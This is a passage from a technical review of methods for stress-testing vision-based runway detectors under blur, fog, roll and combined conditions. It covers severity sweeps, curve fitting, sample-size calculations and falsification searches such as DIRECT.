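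*Evaluation of influences of frequency and amplitude on image degradation* describes a better model, a rig for studying satellite vibration in which a camera takes pictures while a sensor measures the movement of a vibrating table. Testers can use the measured movement to calculate the blur in each picture in pixels. For a landing camera, the table has to rotate the camera or shake the whole mount, because straight-line movement hardly blurs a distant target. In flight, testers cannot control the vibration, but they can use a gyroscope and a log of exposure times to calculate the blur in every frame and group the results by severity.

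### Detectors on blurred images

Published tests of runway detectors under blur seem to be lacking, so the nearest evidence comes from tests of detecting small drones in camera images. Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Adverse Weather and Image Distortions on Vision-Based UAV Detection*, trained detectors on clean images and tested them on 2,528 images at three levels of artificial motion blur. They then retrained the detectors with blurred, noisy and rainy images added to the training data. The table gives mAP at a minimum IoU of 0.5 for four of the five detectors.

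| Detector | No blur | Low | Medium | High | High, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 0.956 | 0.934 | 0.656 | 0.219 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.186 | 0.630 |
| RetinaNet | 0.844 | 0.756 | 0.379 | 0.129 | 0.441 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.824 | 0.749 | 0.390 | 0.103 | 0.473 |

Low blur lowered YOLOv5m's score by about 2 points, and high blur lowered it by 74. The paper's abstract gives the larger drop as 77.0 points, but 77.0 is the percentage of its clean score that the detector lost. Levy Birkental and colleagues repeat the 77.0-point figure in their summary of the paper.

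Retraining tripled YOLOv5m's score at high blur and lowered its score on clean images by only one point. The training and test images had the same kind of artificial blur, so the gain might be smaller with real camera shake. Munir and colleagues found that detection can drop sharply between mild and severe blur. They define their three blur levels by filter size but do not give the sizes in pixels, so an engineer cannot use the results to set a blur limit for a runway 7 pixels wide.

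### From single frames to a whole approach

Most robustness benchmarks alter each frame separately and ignore the links between frames, as *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) points out. A landing system uses those links, for example by looking for the runway near where it last appeared in the image or by combining successive position estimates in a filter.

If a gust turns the nose at 10° per second, a runway 6,000 m away shifts 5 pixels between frames at 30 frames per second. That is most of the runway's width in the image, and its new box has an IoU of only 0.13 with the old one. A tracker that matches boxes by overlap may lose the runway or switch to a parallel one, even though the detector found the runway in both frames. *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) first aligns neighbouring frames to cancel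 the camera's movement, and its full method detected objects in drone video better than a standard YOLOv8n. Blur also makes some tracking harder. *CUAHN-VIO* (2022) found that, in fast drone flights, a conventional tracker could follow far fewer distinctive points as blur increased.

Recall does not measure how long the runway stays lost. In a one-minute video at 30 frames per second, a recall of 0.90 means 180 missed frames. Those frames could be scattered through the video or form one six-second gap in which the aircraft flies 420 m. *STORM* (2025), a study of object tracking, imitates rapid motion by dropping each frame with a probability of 0.1. The chance of losing all 15 frames in a given half-second is then 10⁻¹⁵, so the test will almost never produce a gap that long. A landing test should remove or blur whole runs of frames, then record the longest gap, the time to find the runway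 again and any switch to another runway.

Smooth output can still be inaccurate. *Instant Video Models* (2025) defines stability by how little a network's output changes between neighbouring frames, regardless of whether the output is correct. A detection box frozen in one place would be perfectly stable by this definition, even though the runway moves in the image. A landing test should therefore track how the position error changes over time.

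A filter can hide an error and make it last longer. For example, a simple filter might add 10% of each new position estimate to 90% of the previous result, 30 times a second. If a single blurred frame puts the aircraft 200 m off, the filtered position moves by only 20 m, but the error takes 0.7 seconds to fall below 2 m. If shake causes the same 200 m error for a full second, the filtered position ends up 192 m off and is still about 20 m off 0.7 seconds after the vision system recovers. A filter that rejects estimates far from its prediction would block the single bad frame, but after a long gap it might also reject correct estimates.

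Some systems cover gaps with old information. The legged-robot software in *LOVON* (2025) replaces each blurred frame with the last clear one. On an aircraft flying at 70 m/s, a frame half a second old gives a position 35 m out of date, while the detector still reports a runway with high confidence. Brief gaps are less of a problem. The drone in *Visual Servoing Approach for Autonomous UAV Landing on a Moving Vehicle* (2021) finishes its landing after losing sight of the target, but only because the gap generally lasts 30 to 70 ms. Testers should therefore record the raw estimate, the filtered estimate and the age of the last image used in the filtered estimate.

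## Finding the severity at which detection fails

A response curve gives the probability of correct detection at each severity of a stressor. The failure threshold is the severity at which that probability falls below the required level. To find it for one stressor, a tester works through five steps:

1. Write down the requirement: what counts as a correct output, at what distance, with what confidence cut-off, and how many misses are acceptable.
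2. Run the detector on the same images at a few widely spaced severities, from none to well past the point of failure.
3. Add more severities around the point where detection starts to drop.
4. Fit a curve to the results and read off the severity at which it crosses the required level.
5. Report that severity with its uncertainty.

Many published robustness tests do only the second step, at severities that somebody else chose.

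### Benchmarks with five fixed levels

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of altered photographs for testing image classifiers. It contains 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise, each at five levels of severity. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) extended this approach to object detectors and came with software that can corrupt any image. Fixed severity levels let researchers compare networks on identical images, and many researchers still use them.

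Severity levels have no physical unit, so level 3 of one corruption may do much more harm than level 3 of another. In *SwordBench* (2026), one type of noise visibly lowered a classifier's accuracy starting at level 3, and another only at level 4. The benchmark left out level 5 because the corruption often hid the object completely.

All five levels can also miss the point of failure. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models had to choose the correct label from four options for a marked object in each of up to 1,000 photographs. Fauzan and Surya added fog at eight visibilities, each half the previous one, from 250 m to 1.95 m. Accuracy stayed close to its fog-free value down to 62.5 m, then collapsed, reaching the level of guessing by 3.9 m.

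They then matched ImageNet-C's five fog levels to visibilities by comparing the contrast left in the images. The median visibilities were 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m, so even the thickest ImageNet-C fog was too thin to cause the collapse. Accuracy varied by 2.2 percentage points across the five levels, compared with 55.4 over the full range of visibilities, so a tester who used only ImageNet-C would have concluded that fog hardly affects these models.

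The conversion to metres is rough because it relies on estimated distances, and the visibility matched to a given fog level varied more than sixfold between images. Fauzan and Surya adopted this measure of contrast after their original one didn't show visibility falling as the fog level rose. But the models' nearly constant accuracy across the five levels doesn't depend on the conversion.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) replaced fixed severity levels with a test set that covers the whole range of visual change. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) still groups images by type of weather, and gives each detector's percentage drop in performance in fog, rain, snow and darkness. These figures are useful for comparing detectors, but they don't show the visibility below which a detector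 fails.

### Fixing the requirement

Suppose a team is testing a runway detector in fog, 2,500 m from the runway threshold. It might require the detector, at a confidence cut-off of 0.5, to output a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 on at least 99% of approaches. If the team also needs an accurate position, it can set a maximum position error and derive a second failure threshold from the same images. The position will probably fail in thinner fog than the box, because a box can meet the IoU requirement while its corners are several pixels off.

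The severity at which detection fails depends heavily on the permitted miss rate. Fauzan and Surya define their threshold as the visibility at which accuracy is halfway between its clean value and guessing. For one of their models, Qwen3-VL-2B, that is 12.4 m. Interpolating between their published accuracies shows that the same model falls below 95% correct at about 47 m, almost four times the visibility. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020), a study of networks that recognise the same person in different pictures, also uses a halfway point, defined as half the clean accuracy. Halfway points are good for comparing networks, because accuracy changes fastest there and the threshold is easy to locate, but a landing system that misses half of all runways is far beyond its safe limit.

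The team should choose the confidence cut-off before the stress test, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani did for their search-and-rescue detectors. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, warn that choosing it afterwards can make a system look more reliable than it is. The team also needs to set the cut-off again and repeat the stress test after retraining a detector, because a cut-off that suits one trained network may not suit the next. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) calculated the highest usable cut-off for a range of pedestrian detectors and found that it varied greatly even between training runs of the same design.

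### Sweeping from coarse to fine

For fog, it makes sense to space the first severities by equal ratios. At 2,500 m, five optical ranges from 12,500 m down to 1,667 m cover everything from light haze to almost no contrast. Suppose the team has one image from each of 200 approaches and gets these results:

| Optical range | Runways found, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 12,500 m | 200 |
| 7,550 m | 200 |
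| 4,560 m | 199 |
| 2,760 m | 151 |
| 1,667 m | 0 |

Recall falls below 99% at an optical range somewhere between 4,560 and 2,760 m, so the next images should have ranges of perhaps 4,200, 3,800, 3,400 and 3,100 m. More images at 10,000 m would add little. The drone detector in the ten-level fog test also lost more than half its recall within the first three foggy levels.

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) show that stopping after the coarse sweep can put the threshold too low. They added noise to the camera images of an AI driving planner at strengths of 10, 30, 50 and 70. They required the average error in the planned path to stay within 15% of its value on clean images, which allowed an error of 2.209 m across 1,558 driving clips. The error at a noise strength of 70 was 2.214 m, only 5 mm over the limit, so they reported a threshold of 50. A finer sweep would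 probably have put it just below 70.

Their sweep also ended too early to find every threshold. In four of the six types of manoeuvre with enough clips, the planner still met the requirement at the highest strength tested, so the true threshold is at least 70, but its exact value is unknown. A tester should report such a result as a lower bound and, if possible, extend the sweep.

Testing more severities takes little effort when software creates the images, but each one takes time to test on a shaker table or in flight. Trials also take time in tests of human vision, and *Learning to Observe* (2019) describes adaptive methods, such as QUEST, that reduce the number of trials by choosing each new stimulus close to the current estimate of the threshold.

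### Linear search and bisection

The tester can also search for the point of failure in each image separately. A linear search raises the severity in small equal steps until the output becomes wrong. Bisection starts with one severity at which the detector succeeds and a higher one at which it fails, then tests the midpoint. If the detector succeeds there, the search continues in the upper half of the interval, and otherwise in the lower half. Locating a failure to within 1% of the full range takes up to 101 tests with a linear search and about seven with bisection.

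Bisection is only safe if a detector that has failed at one severity also fails at every higher one. Suppose a tester blurs one image by 0 to 16 pixels, and the detector behaves as follows:

| Blur | 0–4 px | 5–7 px | 8–10 px | 11–16 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Found | Missed | Found | Missed |

Bisection begins at 8 pixels, where the detector finds the runway. It then tests 12 (missed), 10 (found) and 11 (missed). The tester reports that the detector first fails at 11 pixels, but it first fails at 5. Bisection tests no severity in the first range where the detector fails.

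A linear search in steps of one pixel would find the failure at 5 pixels on the sixth test. With steps of four pixels, it would make nearly the same mistake as bisection, because the detector succeeds at 0, 4 and 8 and fails at 12. A linear search reliably finds only gaps at least as wide as its steps.

Detection can fail at one severity and recover at a higher one even when the average score falls smoothly. Average detection scores fell steadily in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, for example, but recoveries in a few images would not show up if other images failed at the same severities. The tester should run the full linear search on a sample of images and count how often detection recovers. Bisection can then narrow the interval between the last success and the first failure.

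### Fitting a response curve

The recall measured at each severity is slightly off by chance, and the threshold usually falls between two tested severities. Fitting a smooth curve to all the results deals with both problems. A common choice is the logistic curve,

P(x) = (1 − λ) / (1 + exp((x − α)/s))

where x is the severity and P the probability of correct detection. The drop is centred on α, and s determines how gradual it is. The lapse rate λ is the share of misses that have nothing to do with the stressor, such as an unusually pale runway that the detector misses even in clear air. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) uses lapse rates in the same way for errors that people make even when a stimulus is easy to perceive.

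Software finds the values of α, s and λ that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) fits a logistic curve without a lapse rate to the results of an AI crack detector, using crack length or its logarithm, whichever fits better. A tester can likewise use severity or its logarithm.

For fog at a fixed distance, a convenient measure of severity is x = 3 × distance / optical range, which is the exponent βd in the fog equation. Suppose the 200 approaches above give α = 3, s = 0.25 and no lapses. Recall P(x) is then 0.50 at an optical range of 2,500 m, 0.90 at about 3,060 m and 0.99 at about 4,050 m.

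The last figure is the least certain, because it comes from the flat part of the curve, where there are few misses to fit. It also depends on the type of curve used. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026), a study of people looking for flaws in images of welds, uses a probit curve, which is based on the normal distribution. A probit curve with the same ranges for recalls of 0.50 and 0.90 would reach 0.99 at about 3,750 m, a 300 m difference due only to the shape of the curve.

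The lapse rate has a similar effect. If the detector misses 0.5% of runways even in clear air, and α and s stay the same, recall drops below 0.99 at a visibility of about 4,470 m instead of 4,050 m. If it misses 1% in clear air, any further misses caused by fog take recall below 0.99, so the team has to improve the detector or relax the requirement.

The tester can estimate the threshold's uncertainty by bootstrap resampling. Software draws 200 approaches at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and fits a new curve to get a new threshold. After a thousand or more repetitions, the spread of the thresholds shows how much the result depends on which approaches were in the test. All the foggy versions of an approach must stay together in each draw, because they are not independent. Priyadershi and Frtunikj resampled whole driving clips for this reason. With only four noise strengths,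 their 95% interval for the lane-keeping threshold ran from 10 to 70, the entire range tested.

Aircraft maintenance has long used thresholds that include uncertainty. According to *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), inspectors must be able to detect a crack of critical size with a probability of 90%, demonstrated with 95% confidence. The weld study therefore gives both the flaw size at which its fitted curve reaches 90% and a larger size that allows for uncertainty in the curve. A fog test can do the same. If 95% of the resampled curves reach the required recall at an optical range of 4,600 m or less, the team should report 4,600 m alongside the best estimate of 4,050 m.

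### How many approaches a test needs

A fitted curve depends on assumptions about its shape, so it is worth checking the detector directly at the claimed threshold. If its true recall there is R, it will find the runway in n independent images in a row with probability Rⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 0.99, n must be large enough that a detector with a recall of exactly 0.99 would pass no more than 5% of the time:

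n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 images without a miss, or 459 for 99% confidence. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) also gives the figure of 459. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use the same formula to plan tests of age-estimation software, but treat it as a rule of thumb because real cases vary in difficulty.

A good detector can easily fail this test. With a true recall of 0.995, it has only a 22% chance of finding all 299 runways, and even with 0.999 the chance is 74%. Allowing one or two misses makes the test fairer, but it takes more images. These numbers are for 95% confidence:

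| Recall to demonstrate | No misses | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team must decide how many misses to allow before the test starts. If it plans for 299 images, sees one miss and then extends the test to 473, a detector with a recall of exactly 0.99 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

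The 299 images must also come from separate approaches. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 299 frames in ten seconds, but they all show the same runway in the same light, so they count as little more than one case. The simplest solution is to use one frame per approach, taken at the distance the requirement specifies. Alternatively, the team can score each whole approach as a pass or a fail, for example failing it if the detector loses the runway for more than a second. If failures depend mainly on the airport, the test needs approaches to 299 different airports.

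Few datasets are large enough, and test sets of real bad weather are especially small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a set of real road scenes, has 101 images. A detector that made no mistakes on them would demonstrate a recall of only 0.971, even if the images were independent. Simulated fog makes the task easier because the team can collect 299 approaches in clear weather and reuse them at every severity.

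### The first-failure test

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, set out to find the point at which road detectors fail, and criticised earlier benchmarks for using a few fixed levels. They run a detector on a normal photograph x and note the class and box of the object it finds. They then alter the photograph with an effect φ at strength i, where 0 is no change and 1 is the effect's maximum, and run the detector again. The two outputs agree if the class is the same and the boxes overlap by more than a set tolerance. The first failure is the lowest strength at which they disagree:

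FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) disagrees with M(x) }

M stands for the detector, and FFC for "first failure coefficient". The detector's score for an effect is the average over all the photographs.

They used 100 photographs, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, and seven effects: fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening. They tested four pretrained detectors with a linear search in steps of 2.5%. The work took less than 11 hours on a desktop computer, so bisection would have saved little useful time. The table shows the average severity at first failure, with the standard deviation across photographs in brackets.

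| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.700 (0.184) | 0.590 (0.261) | 0.611 (0.275) | 0.542 (0.251) |
| Rain | 0.621 (0.204) | 0.394 (0.259) | 0.402 (0.239) | 0.404 (0.209) |
| Snow | 0.365 (0.178) | 0.193 (0.233) | 0.151 (0.177) | 0.125 (0.201) |
| Shadow | 0.512 (0.038) | 0.202 (0.253) | 0.195 (0.211) | 0.104 (0.160) |
| Sun flare | 0.844 (0.136) | 0.504 (0.293) | 0.527 (0.255) | 0.545 (0.367) |
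| Brightening | 1.000 (0.000) | 0.240 (0.315) | 0.250 (0.287) | 0.165 (0.278) |
| Darkening | 0.988 (0.015) | 0.886 (0.244) | 0.905 (0.242) | 0.885 (0.275) |
| **All seven** | **71.9%** | **43.0%** | **43.5%** | **39.6%** |

Faster R-CNN had the highest average for every effect and a large lead overall, but more than a third of its lead over YOLOv11s came from brightening and less than a twentieth came from fog.

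The scores measure whether the detector's output matches its own output on the normal photograph, not whether it is correct, because there is no human label to compare with. A detector that mistakes a signpost for a person and keeps doing so in thick fog gets a perfect score. The experiment also used only the best-recognised object in each picture. If light fog makes a second car the best-recognised one, the outputs may disagree even though the detector still finds both cars. A runway test should compare each output with the runway's true position, which is known from the camera's pose.

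Some of the effects do not increase smoothly. In snow, all four detectors' average confidence dropped sharply between strengths of 0 and 2.5%, then gradually rose again. A detector could therefore fail at the first step and recover in heavier snow, which is when bisection goes wrong. In rain, confidence dropped suddenly at strengths of about 40% and 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drops to the image generator because they affected every detector at once. Three of the average first failures in rain are close to 0.40 and the fourth is 0.62, so these scores may partly reflect where the generator's output changes abruptly.

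Pettersen and Zhu's darkness test does not support their conclusion that the detectors can work effectively at night. The detectors failed only when the picture was almost black, but the pictures were darkened daytime photographs, which lack the noise and motion blur of real night images.

### Why the average is not a safe limit

Pettersen and Zhu interpret Faster R-CNN's average of 0.700 in fog as a limit, and say that relying on the detector above 70% fog strength can be considered dangerous. This implies that it is reasonably safe below 70%. However, an average first failure of 0.700 means that many of the photographs failed earlier. If the first failures follow a normal distribution, half of them are below 0.70. The strength below which 5% of them fall is

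0.700 − 1.645 × 0.184 ≈ 0.40

A requirement that allows a 5% miss rate would put the severity limit at about 0.40, and one that allows 1% would put it at about 0.27. A miss here means a change from the clean output.

Very different detectors can have the same average. A detector that first fails at a severity of 0.70 on every photograph has an average of 0.70. So does one that fails at 0.10 on a third of the photographs and never fails on the rest, because the method counts a photograph without a failure as 1. Pettersen and Zhu recognise that setting a limit may require the standard deviation as well as the average. Using both doesn't always work either. For Detectron2 in snow, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.201, so a normal distribution with those values would put 27% of the first failures below zero, which is impossible.

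A tester who has kept the individual results can estimate the 5% point without the normal approximation, by sorting 100 first failures from lowest to highest and taking about the fifth value. To allow for the small sample, the tester can instead take the second-lowest value, which is below the true 5% point with about 96% confidence. For a 1% miss rate, the sample-size calculation above shows that 299 independent images are enough for the lowest value to be below the true 1% point with 95% confidence.

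The average also depends on how severe the effect is at the software's full strength. The average equals the area under the curve showing the share of photographs still without a failure at each strength. The person re-identification study avoids such areas for effects like blur because they change with the range of severities the experimenter chooses. If the software's maximum fog were twice as thick, and strength were proportional to thickness, most photographs would fail at half their current strength, although the detector would be no worse.

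Converting 0.40 or 0.70 into metres of visibility requires calibrating the generator. Pettersen and Zhu list this calibration as necessary future work, along with matching rain strength to millimetres per hour. For runway images, it is easier to start with an optical range and generate the fog from it.

### Testing a detector before and after retraining

Pettersen and Zhu also used first failures to check whether training on bad weather helps. The autonomous racing team at Oxford Brookes University had a detector, based on YOLOv5s, that finds the cones along a race track. The team had trained a second version on additional images with the same seven kinds of effect. Two later versions had further training, one of them on natural images of bad weather and light. The test set was 100 real pictures of race tracks.

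The original detector scored 83.9% over the seven effects and the second version 89.6%. The later versions did slightly worse than the second but better than the original. Most of the gain came from sun flare, where the score rose from 65% to 92.5%, and brightening, where it rose from 86.7% to 100%. Rain and darkness improved by 2 to 5 points, and fog showed no clear pattern. All the retrained versions did worse than the original in snow, where the best of them scored 69.7%, compared with 72.4% for the original.

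Pettersen and Zhu suggest that too much training brings diminishing returns and may make a detector lose some of its earlier robustness. The sun-flare result is large enough to be convincing, but the drop in snow is less so. If the first failures varied as much between photographs as they did in the first experiment, each average would have a standard error of 2 to 3 points, about the size of that drop. The second version's training data also included extra pictures of orange cones, so the weather effects may not explain the whole improvement.

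The original cone detector scored 83.9%, while the general YOLOv5s detector scored 43.0% on road scenes, although both have the same basic design and were tested with the same effects. In shadow, the scores were 100% and 20.2%. A failure threshold therefore applies only to the trained detector and kind of object it was measured on, so a runway team can't use one from a road test.

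## Searching for failures across combined conditions

A failure threshold for fog applies only under the other conditions used in the test. If the test images were sharp, the threshold may not hold on a shaking aircraft. A real approach can combine haze, a low sun, a long exposure and some roll.

### Haze and blur together

Suppose a runway 2,500 m away is 40 grey levels brighter than the grass beside it. Haze reduces that difference, and blur spreads it over several pixels at the runway's edge. Suppose also that the corner network misplaces the corners when the brightness changes by less than 8 levels per pixel across the edge. The table shows the change per pixel, which is the remaining difference divided by the width of the edge in pixels.

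| | Sharp (1 px edge) | 2 px edge | 3 px edge | 4 px edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, all contrast left | 40 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Optical range 10,800 m, 50% left | 20 | 10 | 6.7, fails | 5, fails |
| Optical range 5,400 m, 25% left | 10 | 5, fails | 3.3, fails | 2.5, fails |

A tester who varies haze and blur separately tests only the top row and left column, where the network always passes, and misses the failures in five of the other six cells. Real networks don't follow such a simple rule, but haze and blur both flatten edges, so a detector that barely works under each alone will probably fail when they occur together. Separate limits on haze and blur would allow all twelve cells, including the five where the network fails.

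### Full grids, pairs and random tests

A full grid of k stressors at n severities each has nᵏ combinations. Six stressors (haze, blur, darkness, sun elevation, sun azimuth and roll) at five severities each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Testing each combination on 299 approaches, the number needed to demonstrate a recall of 0.99, takes about 4.7 million images, or 54 days at one image per second. A seventh stressor with five severities would raise that to 270 days.

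Pairwise coverage needs far fewer combinations because it requires only that each severity of one stressor appear at least once with each severity of every other. With haze, blur and darkness each at severity 0, 1 or 2, the full grid has 27 combinations, but nine are enough to cover all the pairs. The tester runs every combination of haze and blur, and sets darkness to the remainder when haze plus blur is divided by 3. Each level of darkness then occurs once with each level of haze and once with each level of blur. For six stressors at five severities, 25 combinations can cover all the pairs, which cuts the testing time from 54 days to about two hours.

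Those 25 combinations include only a fifth of the possible triples, so they can easily miss a failure that needs haze, blur and darkness together. Extreme severities also waste tests. If the thickest haze makes the detector fail by itself, the detector will fail on all five combinations containing it, and the tester will learn nothing about the other stressors from them. The tester should therefore choose severities that the detector can handle when each stressor is applied alone. After a failure, removing the stressors one by one shows which of them are necessary to cause it.

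Random sampling picks a severity for every stressor by chance. If failures fill 1% of the range of conditions, 299 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting at least one, however many stressors there are. If failures fill 0.1%, the same chance requires 2,995 tests. Random sampling is also a useful baseline, because a more elaborate search is worthwhile only if it finds more failures with the same effort.

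### One failure, a map or a probability

The best search depends on what the tester wants to know. Falsification is an automated search for any conditions that make the system violate its requirement, and one example is enough. A map of the failure region needs tests on both sides of its boundary. The probability of failure needs the map and the frequency of each condition:

P(failure) = Σ p(x) f(x)

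Here p(x) is the share of approaches flown in condition x, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in that condition and 0 if it passes.

In the haze and blur example, suppose that 90% of approaches are in clear air, 8% in the lighter haze and 2% in the thicker haze, and that the edge is 1, 2, 3 or 4 pixels wide on 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of approaches, respectively. If haze and blur are independent, the probability of failure is 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.30, or 1.4%. But hazy days may also be dim, and longer exposures would then blur more of the hazy images. If the edge is at least 2 pixels wide on 80% of approaches in each level of haze, and at least 3 pixels wide on half of them, the probability rises to 5.6%, even though the failure map is the same.

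Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, combined these aims in one adaptive search. They tested a prototype runway detector on images from the X-Plane simulator, varying the descent angle from 1° to 7° and the distance from about 190 m to 7.4 km. After each round of tests, their software fits a Gaussian process, a smooth surface that predicts the chance of failure at every combination and how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks three new tests:

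- One where the prediction is most uncertain, in case there is an undiscovered failure region.
- One where the predicted chance of failure is close to 50%, to locate the boundary more precisely.
- One inside a predicted failure region, with a preference for conditions that are common in operation.

All three kinds of test are necessary. On an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 tests, refining the boundary alone gave a probability that was wrong by 94%, because the search concentrated on one region. Using all three cut the error to 4%.

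The runway detector failed 571 of 999 tests. The search deliberately looked for failures, so this 57% is not the detector's failure rate in service. Weighting the results by how often each condition was assumed to occur gives an estimated miss probability of 0.58%. At those assumed frequencies, 999 random tests would have produced only about six failures.

The 0.58% figure depends heavily on those frequencies, as Moss and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed that descent angles cluster around 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°, and gave more weight to short distances. They recommend learning the frequencies from flight data instead. They also varied only two quantities, neither of which was a stressor such as haze or blur. Each added stressor gives the Gaussian process a larger space to cover.

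### Searching for the worst roll and contrast

In August 2026, Theau and Ducoffe applied falsification to a complete landing pipeline, from image to position. They rotated 100 random images from LARD 2.0 to imitate roll, changed their contrast, and searched for the combination that gave the largest position error for each image. Rolling a camera about its own axis doesn't move it, so the correct position stays the same. An image "survives" if the search finds no error above 1,000 m.

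The study compared three ways of searching for combinations of conditions that caused large errors. The first tried random values for conditions such as roll and contrast. The second, a gradient method called APGD, calculated how small changes in these values would affect the error, then adjusted them in the direction that increased it. The third, GeoRobust, used DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles"), which splits the range of possible values into regions, tests the centre of each, and further divides the most promising ones.

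The gradient search did no better than random sampling when only roll varied, and did worse when contrast varied too. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of roll, from ±2° to ±30°. With roll up to 30° and contrast between 0.4 and 2.5 times normal, almost every image could be made to fail. In a milder test, with roll up to 10° and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the gradient search's median error levelled off at about 500 m, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 m within two seconds per image.

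Theau and Ducoffe explain that the error has many local peaks as roll and contrast change. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a much higher one exists elsewhere. A tester who relied on it would overestimate the system's robustness.

Part of the gap might come from the position solver. The usual PnP solver doesn't supply gradients, so the gradient search used a substitute. Theau and Ducoffe conclude that the substitute didn't cause the gap, because the two solvers had similar median errors on 1,000 unaltered images. But the substitute's average relative error was 59%, compared with a median of 7%, so some of its errors were very large. The solvers may therefore behave differently on badly placed corners, which the search is designed to produce.

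### How DIRECT works

For a single stressor, DIRECT repeats four steps:

1. Test the middle of the range.
2. Divide the range into thirds and test the middle of each new third.
3. Choose the intervals that could still contain the largest error.
4. Divide those into thirds, test the new middles, and return to step 3.

To illustrate the third step, suppose the roll can be anything from −15° to +15°, and the position error is 200 m at 0°, 300 m at −10° and 450 m at +10°. All three intervals are 10° wide, so DIRECT divides the one with the largest error, centered on +10°. This adds tests at 6.7° and 13.3°, with errors of, say, 350 m and 700 m.

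There are now intervals of two sizes. The narrow one around 13.3° has the largest error found so far, but the wide one around −10° covers more untested angles. If the error can change by at most K metres per degree, the first can contain an error of up to 700 + 1.67K and the second up to 300 + 5K. The second limit is larger if K exceeds 120. K is unknown, so DIRECT divides both intervals. In general, it divides every interval that would have the highest possible error for some value of K.

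With two stressors, such as roll and contrast, the intervals become rectangles. The distance from a rectangle's centre to its corner replaces the half-width, and DIRECT divides each chosen rectangle along its longest side. GeoRobust tests more rectangles per round than standard DIRECT, to make full use of a graphics processor.

### How much roll the landing system tolerated

Theau and Ducoffe also grouped the images by distance and measured a critical roll for each group, defined as the smallest range of roll, in either direction, at which fewer than 10% of the images survive. It was around 15° within about 2,600 m of the runway and about 30° farther out.

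At these angles, the search has already found failures on more than 90% of the images, so they are not safe limits. They are also added to any roll already in the original image. The difference between near and far may partly reflect the training data, since LARD 2.0 allows 30° of roll far from the runway but only 10° close to it.

The 1,000 m error limit is very loose for a landing. At 280 m from the threshold, LARD 2.0's approach cone extends only 15 m to each side, yet an image would still pass if the system placed the aircraft 500 m to the side of the runway. The limit also grows relative to distance as the aircraft approaches, from 17% at 6,000 m to 50% at 2,000 m. A stricter limit that shrinks as the aircraft approaches would produce lower critical rolls, especially close to the runway.

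If the detector misses the runway or returns fewer than four corners, there is no position to score, so Theau and Ducoffe assign an error of 5,000 m. Every missed runway therefore counts as a failure. This is reasonable for a system that must always give a position, but a crew would notice a missed runway and might not notice a false position, and the survival rate doesn't separate the two.

The penalty also affects which failures the search reports. If the detector misses the runway at one roll angle and gives a position 3,000 m off at another, a search for the largest error will return the miss. Testers more worried about false positions should run a second search in which a missed runway scores zero.

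### What the convergence guarantee requires

DIRECT comes with a mathematical guarantee that it will approach the largest error if it runs for long enough. The guarantee relies on a finite limit to how fast the error can change, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Theau and Ducoffe show that the landing pipeline has this property under three conditions:

- The same box remains the most confident one throughout the range.
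- The predicted corners move at a limited rate as the roll or contrast changes.
- The corners never form a layout that makes the PnP calculation unstable.

The whole pipeline's limit is then at most the product of the limits for the corner network, the PnP solver and the error calculation.

The first condition breaks if the detector's confidence in a taxiway exceeds its confidence in the runway at, say, 12° of roll, because the system then switches to the taxiway's corners and the position estimate jumps. If confidence in the runway instead falls below the cut-off, the error jumps to 5,000 m. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover these two failures, which are among the most serious. DIRECT can still find them, since it would eventually test an angle inside any failing range, but we can't know in advance how many tests it would need.

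Even without such jumps, a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists unless the tester knows K. If the error in the example could change by at most 100 m per degree, no error in the interval around 0° could exceed 700 m, and the tester could rule that interval out. DIRECT is convenient because it needs no value for K, but without one it can't rule out intervals in this way.

Theau and Ducoffe report that, for roll of up to 15°, GeoRobust reduced the area that could contain the worst case by over 80% within ten rounds. They describe the excluded area as mathematically safe, which is too strong. In the example, DIRECT skips the interval around 0° because other intervals look more promising, but the largest error could still be at a narrow peak at 3°. Standard DIRECT keeps skipped intervals and may return to them later.

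### Searching whole simulated landings

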